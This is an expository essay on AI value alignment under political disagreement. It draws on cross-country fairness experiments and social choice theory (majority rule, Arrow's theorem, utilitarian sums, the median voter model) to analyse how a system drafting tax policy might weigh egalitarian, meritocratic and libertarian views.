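# Whose values an AI system should serve when people disagree about redistribution and state coercion

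## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend and value. Much of it is the engineering problem of getting a system to do reliably what someone wants. The rest concerns whose intentions and values the system should follow. People disagree on principle about some subjects, so a system that serves one person well works against another. Two long-standing disagreements of this kind are over how far the state should redistribute wealth and how far it may coerce people.

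A finance ministry might ask an AI system to draft next year's income tax to reflect the public's values. Part of the public thinks large inequalities are unjust and that a steep tax is the ordinary way to correct them. Another part thinks the steep tax is unjust because it takes, under threat of punishment, what people acquired honestly. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, wrote in 1974 that redistribution through compulsory taxation is "morally on par with forced labor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Redistribution* (2004), egalitarians have often answered that meeting people's basic needs requires such taxes, and that they are legitimate even if they are morally objectionable in some respect. Thomas Scanlon replied to Nozick that taxation and forced labour may well lie on one continuum of interference, but that nobody has to be indifferent between them. A libertarian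 can accept this and still deny that the state may tax people for redistribution.

Even if the system could correctly predict how every possible tax schedule would affect wages and poverty, it would still have to choose a top rate to finish the draft. Copying last year's rate is also a choice, and it suits some people better than others.

### Redistribution and state coercion

Redistribution means changing who holds income or wealth, by taxes, transfers or other rules, from what it would otherwise be. The hardest part of this definition to apply is "what it would otherwise be". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim that redistribution has happened needs four things: the people or groups whose holdings changed, a baseline to compare with, a mechanism that caused the change, and the goods that moved. The choice of people or groups can by itself determine whether the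 claim is true. Suppose the average holdings of the richest fifth rise from 5 to 6 and those of the poorest fifth fall from 3 to 2, while two particular people, John and Sally, hold what they held before. Wealth has moved between the fifths but not between John and Sally.

The baseline is harder to define. It might be last year's distribution, or the distribution that would exist with no income tax at all. Without an income tax, jobs and wages would be different, and nobody can say with much confidence what anyone would earn, so it is a mistake to treat pay before tax as the no-tax distribution, as people often do. Some taxes arguably redistribute nothing, because they charge people for public services they use or for damage they do, as a carbon tax does. But whether a tax fits that description also depends on the baseline, since a taxpayer who never draws on a welfare programme may still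 get something for her money if the programme lowers the crime rate in her street.

Some people use "redistribution" more narrowly, to mean taking what rightfully belongs to someone else. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel object that pay before tax has no special moral status, since tax law is part of the law that determines what anyone owns. Libertarians can reply that pay before tax does have that status, because it shows what other people thought a person's contribution was worth. The definition above doesn't settle this dispute, because it counts a change as redistribution whether or not the losers had a right to what they lost. It also applies whichever direction the money goes, so a tax cut for high earners counts too.

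State coercion means making people comply with a rule by threat of penalty or force. Law enforcement is one of the clearest cases in the tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces from Aquinas to the present. Nozick's 1969 analysis shows how an income tax can be coercive. The state wants to stop a person from keeping the money she owes, so it threatens her with a fine or prison, which makes keeping it less attractive than paying. She believes the threat and pays, partly to avoid the penalty. On this account, avoiding the penalty must be part of her reason for paying. For the ministry, this means that the same statute coerces a libertarian but not her convinced egalitarian neighbour, who would have paid gladly.

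Hardly anyone thinks coercion is always wrong. Even a state that taxes lightly, to pay for courts and police, collects the money by threat. But people disagree about what counts as coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* limits the term to force or threats that control what a person does, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation, whereas John Stuart Mill also included the pressure of public opinion. People also disagree about whether a state coerces those who own little when it enforces property rights. Market exchange does at least depend on laws that the state enforces coercively, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* points out.

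A person's view on redistribution does not determine their view on coercion. Some critics of the welfare state hold that the well-off have a duty to help the poor, but that nobody may force them to perform it. Someone else might accept forceful policing but want almost no transfers. The ministry's system would therefore need to learn what coercion people accept, as well as how equal they would like incomes to be.

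### From preferences to a single answer

A preference is a person's ranking of options from better to worse. Where the strength of a preference matters, a number called a utility represents it. Preferences can reflect convictions as well as self-interest, so a rich woman may prefer the tax that costs her most. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, favours the word "values" because "preferences" may be too narrow for everything people hold. The caution is fair, since a belief that taxation wrongs people is not much like a taste for coffee. But a procedure for choosing among tax policies needs at least some comparison of them from each person, whatever their reasons.

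Value learning means inferring what an AI system should aim at from people's choices, ratings or statements. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, developers usually use a reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model on many such picks until it can score responses that no annotator has seen. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

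Each response gets one score, whoever the user is. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a truth they all share. That may be a good enough approximation when annotators judge whether a summary is accurate, but not when they disagree about taxes. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer a response defending a steep tax and 40 prefer one attacking it, the 40 may have misread the text or may hold a different principle. The comparison data look the same in both cases, and training produces a single score either way. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that alignment methods often combine people's values in this way, implicitly or indirectly.

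An aggregation rule is a procedure, such as majority voting, that turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. Seth Baum notes that a market is also an aggregation rule, in which buyers steer production with their money and the wealthy count for more. That weighting is debatable on most subjects, but on redistribution it is circular, because the existing distribution of wealth would determine how much say each person has over how wealth is distributed.

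### One user, or everyone

The ministry's system has a different task from an assistant that answers one person at a time. If one user wants the best case for a wealth tax and another wants the best case against it, the assistant can help both. A separable decision is one that each person or group can settle for itself, such as how much to give to charity or whether to join a commune that pools its income. A national tax rate is a shared decision, with one outcome for everyone, including those who argued for another rate.

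Systems of the first kind can become systems of the second. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. They benefit from driving fast, but the extra pollution affects everyone else, who had no say in how the car drives. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed, a difference that adds up across all the world's cars. An assistant that helps each client pay as little tax as the law allows raises a similar problem, because the tax they save would have funded public spending.

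Shared decisions cause most of the difficulty, because people who disagree about the top tax rate must still live under a single rate, even if an assistant gives each of them a different answer.

### Fair principles in place of true ones

There is a serious argument against the ministry trying to have its system simply apply the correct theory of justice. Nobody has a theory that warrants the confidence, since each main candidate in Western moral philosophy either leads to conclusions that most people find hard to accept or leaves too much open. Even if someone found the right theory, she could not prove it to everyone else, because people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different views about how to live. John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building her theory into a powerful system would mean governing people by a doctrine they reject, even if it were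 true. On this argument, it is better to look for principles for AI systems that people can accept as fair while they go on disagreeing about morality.

Such principles might come from what people of different creeds already agree on, such as basic human rights. They might also come from what people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth or beliefs, which Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", or from voting or some other way of combining people's views.

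Redistribution is a hard case for each of these. Rights against violence have wide support, but rights to food, housing or health care, which someone has to pay for, have much less. People behind the veil, not knowing whether they will turn out poor, might well favour equality, but a libertarian will object that the veil hides who earned what, which decides who is entitled to it. Someone who thinks no majority may tax some people to fund transfers to others will not regard a vote on the matter as neutral either. The argument for fairness still counts heavily against a designer who would install her own politics, but it does not supply a procedure that is neutral in the dispute.

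### Three choices that designers have to make

Somebody has to specify the procedure, whatever it is. Baum breaks this job into three choices: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them).

Standing is already hard to settle in the ministry's case. Registered voters are the obvious group, but children will live with the tax system longer than today's voters, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. People not yet born will service the debt if the tax raises too little.

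Different ways of measuring a person's values can give different answers, so choosing between them is not just a technical matter. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save fuel, and either the driving or the answers could reflect her true view. Similarly, a man might vote for higher taxes and pay an accountant to reduce his own. The differences between methods can be very large. In a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, where later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, where the future counts for nothing. Some of the variation came from differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from the method.

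Designers cannot leave these choices to the AI system, because the system needs them before it can consult anyone. Baum compares this to women's right to vote, which women in the United States and elsewhere first got when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that following society's views relieves designers of much less ethical responsibility than they may hope, and that choosing an ethical theory outright becomes more attractive by comparison. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from nearly the same list of choices (which people give input, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine it) but is more hopeful. It argues that designers should use social choice theory, the established study of collective decisions, to make these choices well.

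Baum is right that every design contains some of its designer's ethics, but some designs contain more than others, and he accepts that consulting people reduces what the designer imposes. A ministry that decides to put tax rates to a vote, with one vote per adult, has decided less than a ministry that sets a top tax rate of 60 per cent. The difference shrinks when the designer already knows how opinion divides, because the designer can then predict which tax a voting rule will produce.

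### An example society

In this example, a society of 100 people must choose one of three tax policies to apply to everyone. Each member holds one of three fairness views, which are principles about which inequalities are fair. Egalitarians think no inequalities are fair, meritocrats accept those that come from performance, and libertarians accept those that come from performance or luck. The table shows the utility of each policy to one member of each group, on a scale from 0 to 10.

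| Group | People | High tax | Middle | Low tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 55 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Meritocrats | 25 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Libertarians | 20 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

All the numbers are invented, and real populations do not divide into three uniform blocs. The utilities represent convictions, not income, so the society may contain rich egalitarians and poor libertarians. Egalitarians find the compromise policy, Middle, acceptable, but libertarians find it nearly as bad as High tax.

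The table rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that a 10 means the same amount for an egalitarian as for a libertarian, which only some aggregation rules require. The second is that every conviction has a finite strength. Baum notes that people often hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything, and that a cap on strength distorts their views. A libertarian who equates High tax with forced labour may think no gain to others could make up for it, and an egalitarian may think the same about leaving people destitute under Low tax, but a score of 0 does not express either view.

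The choice of egalitarians as the majority is arbitrary. The table would work just as well with 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, and swapping the two is a quick way to check whether an argument for or against a rule depends on which side is losing. Later sections apply one rule at a time to the table as it stands.

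## How far people differ on redistribution and state coercion

Economists have measured how many people are egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in many countries. The largest such study is *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, where about 80 per cent of the world's population lives. The polling company Gallup carried out the experiment in 2018 as part of its World Poll, with a representative sample of at least 1,000 people in each country. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in September 2026.

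### Dividing six dollars between strangers

People's answers to questions about taxes reflect both what they think is fair and what they expect to pay or receive. Almås and colleagues therefore made each respondent a spectator, who divides money between two other people and gets none of it. Two workers, hired through an online marketplace, did a small job. One then earned a bonus of 6 dollars and the other earned nothing. The spectator could leave the bonus where it was, move 1.50 dollars of it to the other worker, or split it equally. This choice set the pay of an actual pair of workers.

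Each spectator saw one of three versions, assigned at random. In the luck version, a lottery picked the winner. In the merit version, the winner was the more productive worker. In the third version, a lottery again picked the winner, but half of whatever the spectator took from the winner disappeared, so an equal split left each worker with 2 dollars instead of 3.

The researchers measured inequality in the resulting payments with the Gini coefficient, a standard index that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For two people, it is the difference between their payments divided by the sum. Leaving the bonus alone gives 1, moving 1.50 dollars gives 0.5, and an equal split gives 0. According to *A global geography of justice*, an Il Sole 24 Ore article on the working paper, the average was 0.366 in the luck version, 0.678 in the merit version and 0.417 in the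 costly version.

A difference in performance raised the inequality people accepted by 0.312, while the loss of half the money raised it by 0.051. In the draft of *Fairness Across the World* that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) presented, the effect of losing money was the same size but the effect of performance was smaller, at 0.259. On either figure, performance mattered several times as much as the lost money. This fits poorly with the usual economic treatment of taxation as a trade-off between equality and total income, since most spectators seemed to care more about why one worker had more than the other. The stakes were small, though, and someone who accepts the loss of 2 dollars from a stranger's bonus might still object to a tax that closes factories.

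### Counting the three fairness views

*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) defines each fairness view by how much of workers' joint earnings it gives each worker. Suppose Ana makes 30 items and Ben makes 10, and by luck Ana's sell for 3 dollars each and Ben's for 1. Together they earn 100 dollars. An egalitarian would split the money equally, so Ana would get 50 dollars. A meritocrat would ignore the luck in prices and divide the money in proportion to output, so Ana would get 30/40 of it, or 75 dollars. A libertarian would let each worker keep what their items sold for, so Ana would get 90 dollars.

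In the 60-country experiment, each person made only one choice, which rarely reveals their type. A spectator who splits a lottery prize equally could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. The researchers therefore estimate the share of each type by comparing groups. If each version had 100 spectators and 30 of them split the money equally in the merit version, the egalitarian share would be 30 per cent. If 40 left some inequality in the luck version, the libertarian share would be 40 per cent. The other 70 per cent in the merit version accepted inequality from performance. Subtracting the 40 per cent who would accept it even from luck leaves 30 per cent who are meritocrats.

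This method works only if the groups are alike, which random assignment should ensure, and if everyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from performance. It also places everyone in one of the three types, because the meritocratic share is whatever remains after subtracting the other two.

Il Sole 24 Ore gives the worldwide shares as about 50 per cent meritocratic, 30 per cent egalitarian and just under 20 per cent libertarian. These shares are hard to reconcile with the Ginis in the same article. Since no single choice can produce a Gini above 1, the average of 0.366 in the luck version means that at least 36.6 per cent of spectators left some inequality in place. They all count as libertarians by the definition above, so if 30 per cent are egalitarians, at most about 33 per cent can be meritocrats. A stricter definition, which counts only people who left the whole bonus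 with the lottery winner, would allow a libertarian share of 20 per cent. But then about a third of spectators must have moved part of the bonus for the average to reach 0.366, and they fit none of the three types. The egalitarian figure is possible, since the merit Gini caps it at about 32 per cent, but the other two deserve little weight.

### Norway, the United States and China

Comparisons between countries are safer because the same method applies to each. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) reports an earlier spectator experiment in the United States and Norway. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version. Basing earnings on performance rather than luck raised the average Gini by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway, while the cost of redistribution made almost no difference in either. The American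 sample contained many more libertarians and the Norwegian one many more egalitarians, but the share of meritocrats was about the same in both. Going by this experiment, Americans stand out for their tolerance of inequality due to luck rather than for their belief in merit.

In the 2020 draft of the 60-country study, Norwegians accepted the least inequality from luck and Chinese respondents the most. The ranking for inequality from merit was quite different, with Bangladesh lowest and Vietnam highest. The United States ranked near the middle for luck but fourth highest for merit. The cause of the inequality affected people's choices least in India and China and most in Canada. Jordan and Egypt were among the five countries least willing to accept inequality from luck, so the differences do not simply separate the West from everywhere else.

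Accounts differ on how many people in China accept such inequality. Il Sole 24 Ore gives 35 to 40 per cent for China and parts of East Asia. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published article, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. The press release is the better source because it quotes Almås and fits the draft's ranking. Her co-author Bertil Tungodden likewise describes the libertarian view as most common in those two countries in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*.

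However, people who leave the money alone may not be acting on a libertarian principle. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) asks whether Chinese respondents reject the distinction between merit and luck or merely dislike making the choice. Someone who thinks it is not her place to overturn a result will leave the bonus with the winner in every version, and the method will count her as a libertarian. Tungodden raises another doubt, that people in some cultures don't believe in luck because they think everything that happens has a meaning.

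Further experiments have found the same contrast, but these doubts remain. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes one in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were much more inclined to equalise. But one child had already received the reward, as one worker had in the original experiment, so a reluctance to interfere would again look like a view about fairness.

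### People who fit none of the three

Many people fit none of the three types when a study allows for that result. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 271 Master of Business Administration (MBA) students at Cornell University, whom they regard as a future business and political elite. The students could move any amount of the bonus in steps of 50 cents. In the May 2025 version of the paper, 44.3 per cent of them fit none of the types. Many were what Preuss and colleagues call weak meritocrats, who redistribute more when the inequality comes from luck but still let the lucky worker keep somewhat more.

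Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, had each of 1,975 Americans make two choices, one about luck and one about merit, and used both choices to classify each person. Egalitarians equalised both times, libertarians equalised neither time, and meritocrats equalised after luck but not after merit. A third of the sample fit none of these types.

| Population | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
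|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 countries, as reported by Il Sole 24 Ore | about 30% | about 50% | just under 20% | not given |
| US sample, Harrs and Sterba | 11.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | about 33% |
| Cornell MBA students, Preuss and colleagues | 9.9% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

Estimates of the libertarian share of the American public differ widely between studies, and much of the difference probably comes from the method. One estimate is about 5 per cent, but Preuss and colleagues report that the 23.2 per cent they found among business students is lower than the share in earlier samples of the public. The libertarian column therefore does not show that business students are four times as libertarian as other Americans.

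For the example society, the unclassified third is a bigger problem than the exact percentages. A weak meritocrat might rank the three taxes in the same order as a meritocrat but care much less about which one is chosen. A model that sorts everyone into three blocs will therefore exaggerate how sharply people disagree.

### Different principles, or different beliefs about the facts

A choice about a 6-dollar bonus would be of little use to the finance ministry if it were unrelated to views on real taxes. To test the connection, Harrs and Sterba asked their American respondents about controversial policies, including universal health care and the expansion of unemployment benefits during the coronavirus pandemic. Egalitarians supported redistribution most and libertarians least, with a gap of 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 between the highest and lowest income brackets. The gap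 between egalitarians and libertarians was still 0.53 after the researchers allowed for demographic and economic differences and for beliefs about what causes inequality.

These gaps appeared among both rich and poor respondents, and among both Biden and Trump voters. The main results also held in a sample of more than 10,000 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium, though their spectator choices were only hypothetical. The findings are correlational, so people's views of fairness might shape their politics, or the other way around.

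Meritocrats, the largest type in the American sample, differed on redistribution depending on what they thought caused inequality. Those who believed that inequality in the United States comes mainly from luck were as supportive of redistribution as egalitarians, and those who believed it comes mainly from merit were at least as opposed as libertarians. Two people can therefore have the same view of what is fair but vote for opposing tax policies because they disagree about how the rich got their money. Beliefs about the causes of inequality mattered much less among egalitarians and libertarians.

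The same belief could change votes in the example society. The 25 meritocrats there give High tax a 4 and Low tax a 5, which suits people who think earnings are partly deserved. They might join the egalitarians in a bloc of 80 if they became convinced that wealth is mostly luck, or the libertarians in a bloc of 45 if they became convinced of the opposite. Egalitarians hold a majority either way, so the winner of a simple vote would not change. But in a population like the one Harrs and Sterba sampled, where half the people are meritocratic, a shift in this factual belief could decide the result.

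Worldwide, people tend to attribute inequality to luck and background. *Attitudes to inequality* reports on a 60-country survey that asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, several reasons why the rich are richer than the poor. They rated hard work and natural ability as the least important, and family opportunities ranked first in both richer and poorer countries. Respondents also strongly supported government action, giving an average of 4.19 out of 5 to the statement that their government should aim to reduce economic differences. In the 2020 draft, the United States was the most striking exception to this support.

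Richer and better educated people were less likely to agree that the rich are rich because they have been more selfish, and Almås and colleagues see this as consistent with a self-serving bias. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2022), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, found that most meritocratic spectators moved towards an equal split when they did not know whether performance or luck had produced an inequality.

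This makes choices hard to interpret for a system that learns values from them. The same vote for High tax might come from an egalitarian, from a meritocrat who thinks the rich were lucky, or from a meritocrat who isn't sure and prefers to play safe. If the ministry's system learned that these voters simply like high taxes, it would misjudge the meritocrats as soon as good evidence showed that effort explains more of their country's inequality than they had thought.

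### Coercion is a separate question

Spectator experiments involve no coercion, since nobody threatens the winner with a penalty. In the version Preuss and colleagues ran, the workers never learned who had won, so no one lost money she knew she had. A spectator who splits a lottery prize shows which outcome she thinks is fair, but not whether she would let a government enforce it. The 60-country question about government is not much more informative, since someone can want the state to reduce economic differences and object to most of the ways it could do so.

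The word "libertarian" obscures this gap because it has two meanings. In the experiments, it describes a person who lets inequality from luck stand. In politics, it usually describes a person who objects to the state forcing people to do things, such as paying taxes or giving up drugs. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) studied the political kind, using an online sample that included 11,994 self-described libertarians. These libertarians endorsed individual liberty more strongly, and every other moral principle more weakly, than self-described liberals or conservatives did. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how many people share this outlook.

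In 2013 the Public Religion Research Institute, an American polling organisation, scored a national sample on questions about national security, economic policy and personal liberty. It classed 7 per cent of Americans as consistent libertarians and another 15 per cent as leaning that way. A further 7 per cent were consistently on the opposite side, and just over half had mixed views.

Even people who call themselves libertarian often hold views inconsistent with the label. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 11 per cent of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. About four in ten of them thought the police should be able to stop and search anyone who fits the general description of a suspect, about the same share as in the general public.

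Figures on coercion outside the United States are harder to compare. A separate Science Norway article describes a representative survey in China in which as many as 20 per cent of respondents could count as libertarians because they thought the government should not distribute income at all. The political scientist Cornelius Cappelen, one of the researchers, says this is a far larger group than in the United States. The classification is based only on views about income policy, so it does not measure how much force those respondents would accept from the state for other purposes.

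### The choice of population decides who is in the minority

The 20 libertarians in the example society are a minority only because of where its border runs. Suppose it has a neighbour with 300 people, of whom 180 are libertarians, 60 meritocrats and 60 egalitarians. If an AI system learns from both societies and counts every person equally, libertarians make up half of the 400 people and the egalitarian share falls from 55 per cent to about 29, though no one has changed their mind. If the system gives each society equal weight instead, libertarians have 40 per cent and egalitarians 37.5.

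Real figures for "the world" also depend on how countries are weighted. China and India supplied about a tenth of the respondents in the 60-country study, though more than a third of the world's people live there. For its questions about the causes of inequality, *Attitudes to inequality* gives each country equal weight, so one Norwegian counts as much as roughly 250 Chinese people. Equal weighting is sensible for comparing countries but poor for finding out what most people think. Weighting by population would raise the share of people who accept inequality from luck, because people in China and India are among the most willing to accept it.

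The values a system learns can also depend on which people within a country it learns from. A system that learned from a country's laws instead of its people would be learning from whoever shapes those laws. Preuss and colleagues cite Gilens and Page (2014), who found that whether the United States adopts a policy depends strongly on the support of business groups and the richest tenth, and not on the preferences of the average American. Evidence from other countries is mixed. The MBA students, who may one day belong to that richest tenth, accepted more inequality than the American public, with average Ginis of 0.43 for luck and 0.62 for merit, compared with 0.36 and 0.56 for the public. Making redistribution wasteful also raised the students' average Gini by 0.20, whereas the effect in samples of the general public is close to zero.

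The ministry can reasonably limit whose views count to its residents, since they will pay the tax and live with the results. A company whose model answers questions about tax in 60 countries has no such boundary. If it trains a single model on everyone's judgements, Norwegians who think lottery luck deserves no reward may be outvoted, even though their opinion is ordinary at home. Training a separate model for each country would preserve their majority and every other national majority, but a libertarian in Oslo would then get no support from the many people in China and India who would have made the same choice.

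## Combining the preferences: majorities, sums and the worst-off

Once the finance ministry has decided whose views count, its system still needs a rule for combining them. In the example society of 55 egalitarians, 25 meritocrats and 20 libertarians, four simple rules give different results from the same preferences.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | The policy that beats every other in a two-way vote wins | High tax, 55 to 45 |
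| Utilitarian sum | The policy with the greatest total utility wins | Middle, with 675 against 650 for High tax and 325 for Low tax |
| Worst-off rule | The policy with the best score for its least satisfied group wins | Middle, where the lowest score is 2 rather than 0 |
| Random decider | One person, drawn at random, chooses for everyone | High tax, Middle or Low tax, with chances of 55, 25 and 20 per cent |

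Economists often start with the less controversial test of whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This test cannot settle the tax question, because each policy is some group's favourite and that group would be worse off under any other. Redistribution will rarely pass this test unless the people who pay for it want to. The ministry therefore needs a rule that lets some people's preferences override others'.

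### Majority rule

High tax beats both Middle and Low tax by 55 to 45. The meritocrats side with the libertarians in both votes, but the other 55 people vote together, which is enough to win any majority vote.

There is a strong argument for majority rule when there are only two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must work for any combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. It must also respond to changes of mind, so that one switched vote breaks a tie. A libertarian might reject the equal treatment of options. She could argue for a presumption against taking people's money, similar to the presumption of innocence in jury trials, with a two-thirds majority needed to raise a tax. An egalitarian would object that this favours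 the existing distribution.

May's conditions also do not reflect how much each voter has at stake. Majority rule produces the greatest total utility if everyone's stake is the same. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the total is greatest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. In the choice between High tax and Middle, an egalitarian has a stake of 3, a meritocrat 6 and a libertarian 2. High tax therefore gets 55 × 3 = 165 weighted votes and Middle gets 25 × 6 + 20 × 2 = 190, which is why the utilitarian sum favours Middle.

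### Arrow's theorem

With three or more options, majority rule may produce no winner. Suppose three people vote on how to divide 90 dollars, and each wants as much as possible.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 60 |

B beats A because persons 2 and 3 gain from it. C beats B and A beats C, also by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. To get A, the chair holds a vote between B and C, then puts the winner, C, against A.

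Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority rule. If there are more than two options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a social ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result ranks the options from better to worse, possibly with ties but never in a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
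- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

The theorem is less of a problem for the example society because a tax ministry does not need a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings. The three policies run in order from High tax to Low tax, and everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority rule never cycles and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle of the line. The example society has an even number of members, but the 50th and 51st people in line are both egalitarians, so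 High tax still wins.

This solution works as long as the ministry is choosing one point on a single scale. If it sets separate taxes and benefits for many groups, as real governments do, it may face the same cycles as the three people dividing 90 dollars. The ministry could instead drop the independence condition. The Borda rule does this by awarding points for each option's place in people's rankings. Another option is to use more information than rankings contain.

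The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example of what a rule can miss if it uses only the pattern of preferences. In one case, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a transfer takes a little from Peter and gives it to Paul. In the other, Peter is the poor one, and the transfer still goes to Paul. Paul wants the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so the rule must treat the cases alike. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote of a similar case that one need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement". Libertarians can also object that the rule ignores how Peter got his money. Arrow's conditions do allow a rule to use such facts, but the ministry would have to decide which facts matter, and that is much of what egalitarians and libertarians disagree about.

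### The median voter's tax rate

Black's result leads to a specific prediction about taxes if people vote only for their own financial benefit. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published the best-known model of this kind in 1981, and a simpler version shows how it works.

Everyone pays tax at the same rate, t, and the state divides the revenue equally. If y is a person's own income and m is the mean income, she pays ty and would get back tm if taxation wasted nothing. In practice people work less or avoid tax, and the model represents this loss as t²/2 of mean income. The loss is 2 per cent of mean income at a tax rate of 20 per cent, and 8 per cent at a rate of 40 per cent. Her consumption is then:

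(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)m

When the tax rate t rises slightly, a person with income y loses y and gains (1 − t)m per unit of increase, where m is mean income. Her consumption is highest when the loss and gain are equal, so her preferred rate is t = 1 − y/m. People with no income want a rate of 100 per cent, and people at or above the mean want no tax. Each person's consumption keeps falling as the rate moves further from the one they prefer, so preferences are single-peaked and the median earner's preferred rate wins a majority vote.

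If the mean income is 50,000 dollars and the median is 40,000, the winning rate is 1 − 40,000/50,000, or 20 per cent. The median earner ends up with 41,000 dollars, while someone who earns 100,000 ends up with 89,000. If the median were 30,000 and the mean stayed the same, the rate would be 40 per cent. The model predicts more redistribution where the median earner is further below the mean.

The model ignores fairness and objections to coercion. In it, a rich egalitarian votes for a tax rate of zero and a poor libertarian votes for a high one. It doesn't distinguish between rich people who worked for their money and those who won it, and it counts no harm from being forced to pay beyond the lost money. This is a serious omission, because Harrs and Sterba found that fairness views divided Americans over redistribution more than income did. A system that used this model to interpret votes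 would treat a rich woman's vote for High tax as a mistake.

### Adding up utilities

The utilitarian sum protects a minority better than majority rule does when the majority doesn't much mind compromising. In the example society, it chooses a compromise that most members did not rank first. But if the society had 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, Low tax would win with 675, against 500 for Middle and 300 for High tax, and the egalitarians would get their worst outcome. The results differ because egalitarians score Middle at 7 and libertarians score it at 2.

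This gives people a reason to hide their willingness to compromise. If the 55 egalitarians had scored Middle at 6 instead of 7, High tax would have won by 650 to 620. Rules that use only rankings have a similar weakness. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that always produces a single winner, allows any rankings and has at least three possible outcomes is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority voting avoids this problem when all preferences are single-peaked.

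### How strongly people feel

Suppose the libertarians feel four times as strongly as in the original table, so that their scores for High tax, Middle and Low tax become 0, 8 and 40. Low tax then has the highest total, with 925 against 795 for Middle and 650 for High tax. No one's ranking has changed, so no one would vote differently.

Middle wins as long as the multiplier for libertarians is between 0.375 and about 3.19. But High tax would win if the egalitarians felt only 16 per cent more strongly than the table assumed. The sum therefore depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, and the ministry has no obvious way to do that.

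Neither votes nor choices between gambles reveal how much the gap between her worst and best policies matters to a libertarian, compared with the same gap for an egalitarian. A libertarian who scores High tax at 0, Middle at 2 and Low tax at 10 ranks them in the same order as one who scores them at 0, 8 and 40. On either scale, she is indifferent between Middle for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of Low tax and an 80 per cent chance of High tax, because 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.2 × 40 = 8. Her choices show only that Middle is a fifth of the way from her worst policy to her best. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring utilities within each person, without comparing them between people, is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

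One way to force a comparison is to score everyone's preferences on the same scale, from 0 for their least preferred policy to 10 for their favourite. Middle still wins in the example, but this method treats someone who hardly cares about tax as having as much at stake as someone who cares about nothing else. It can also favour people who are hard to please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is fair to treat a modest person's satisfaction with cheap food as equal to the satisfaction of someone who needs caviar to be satisfied.

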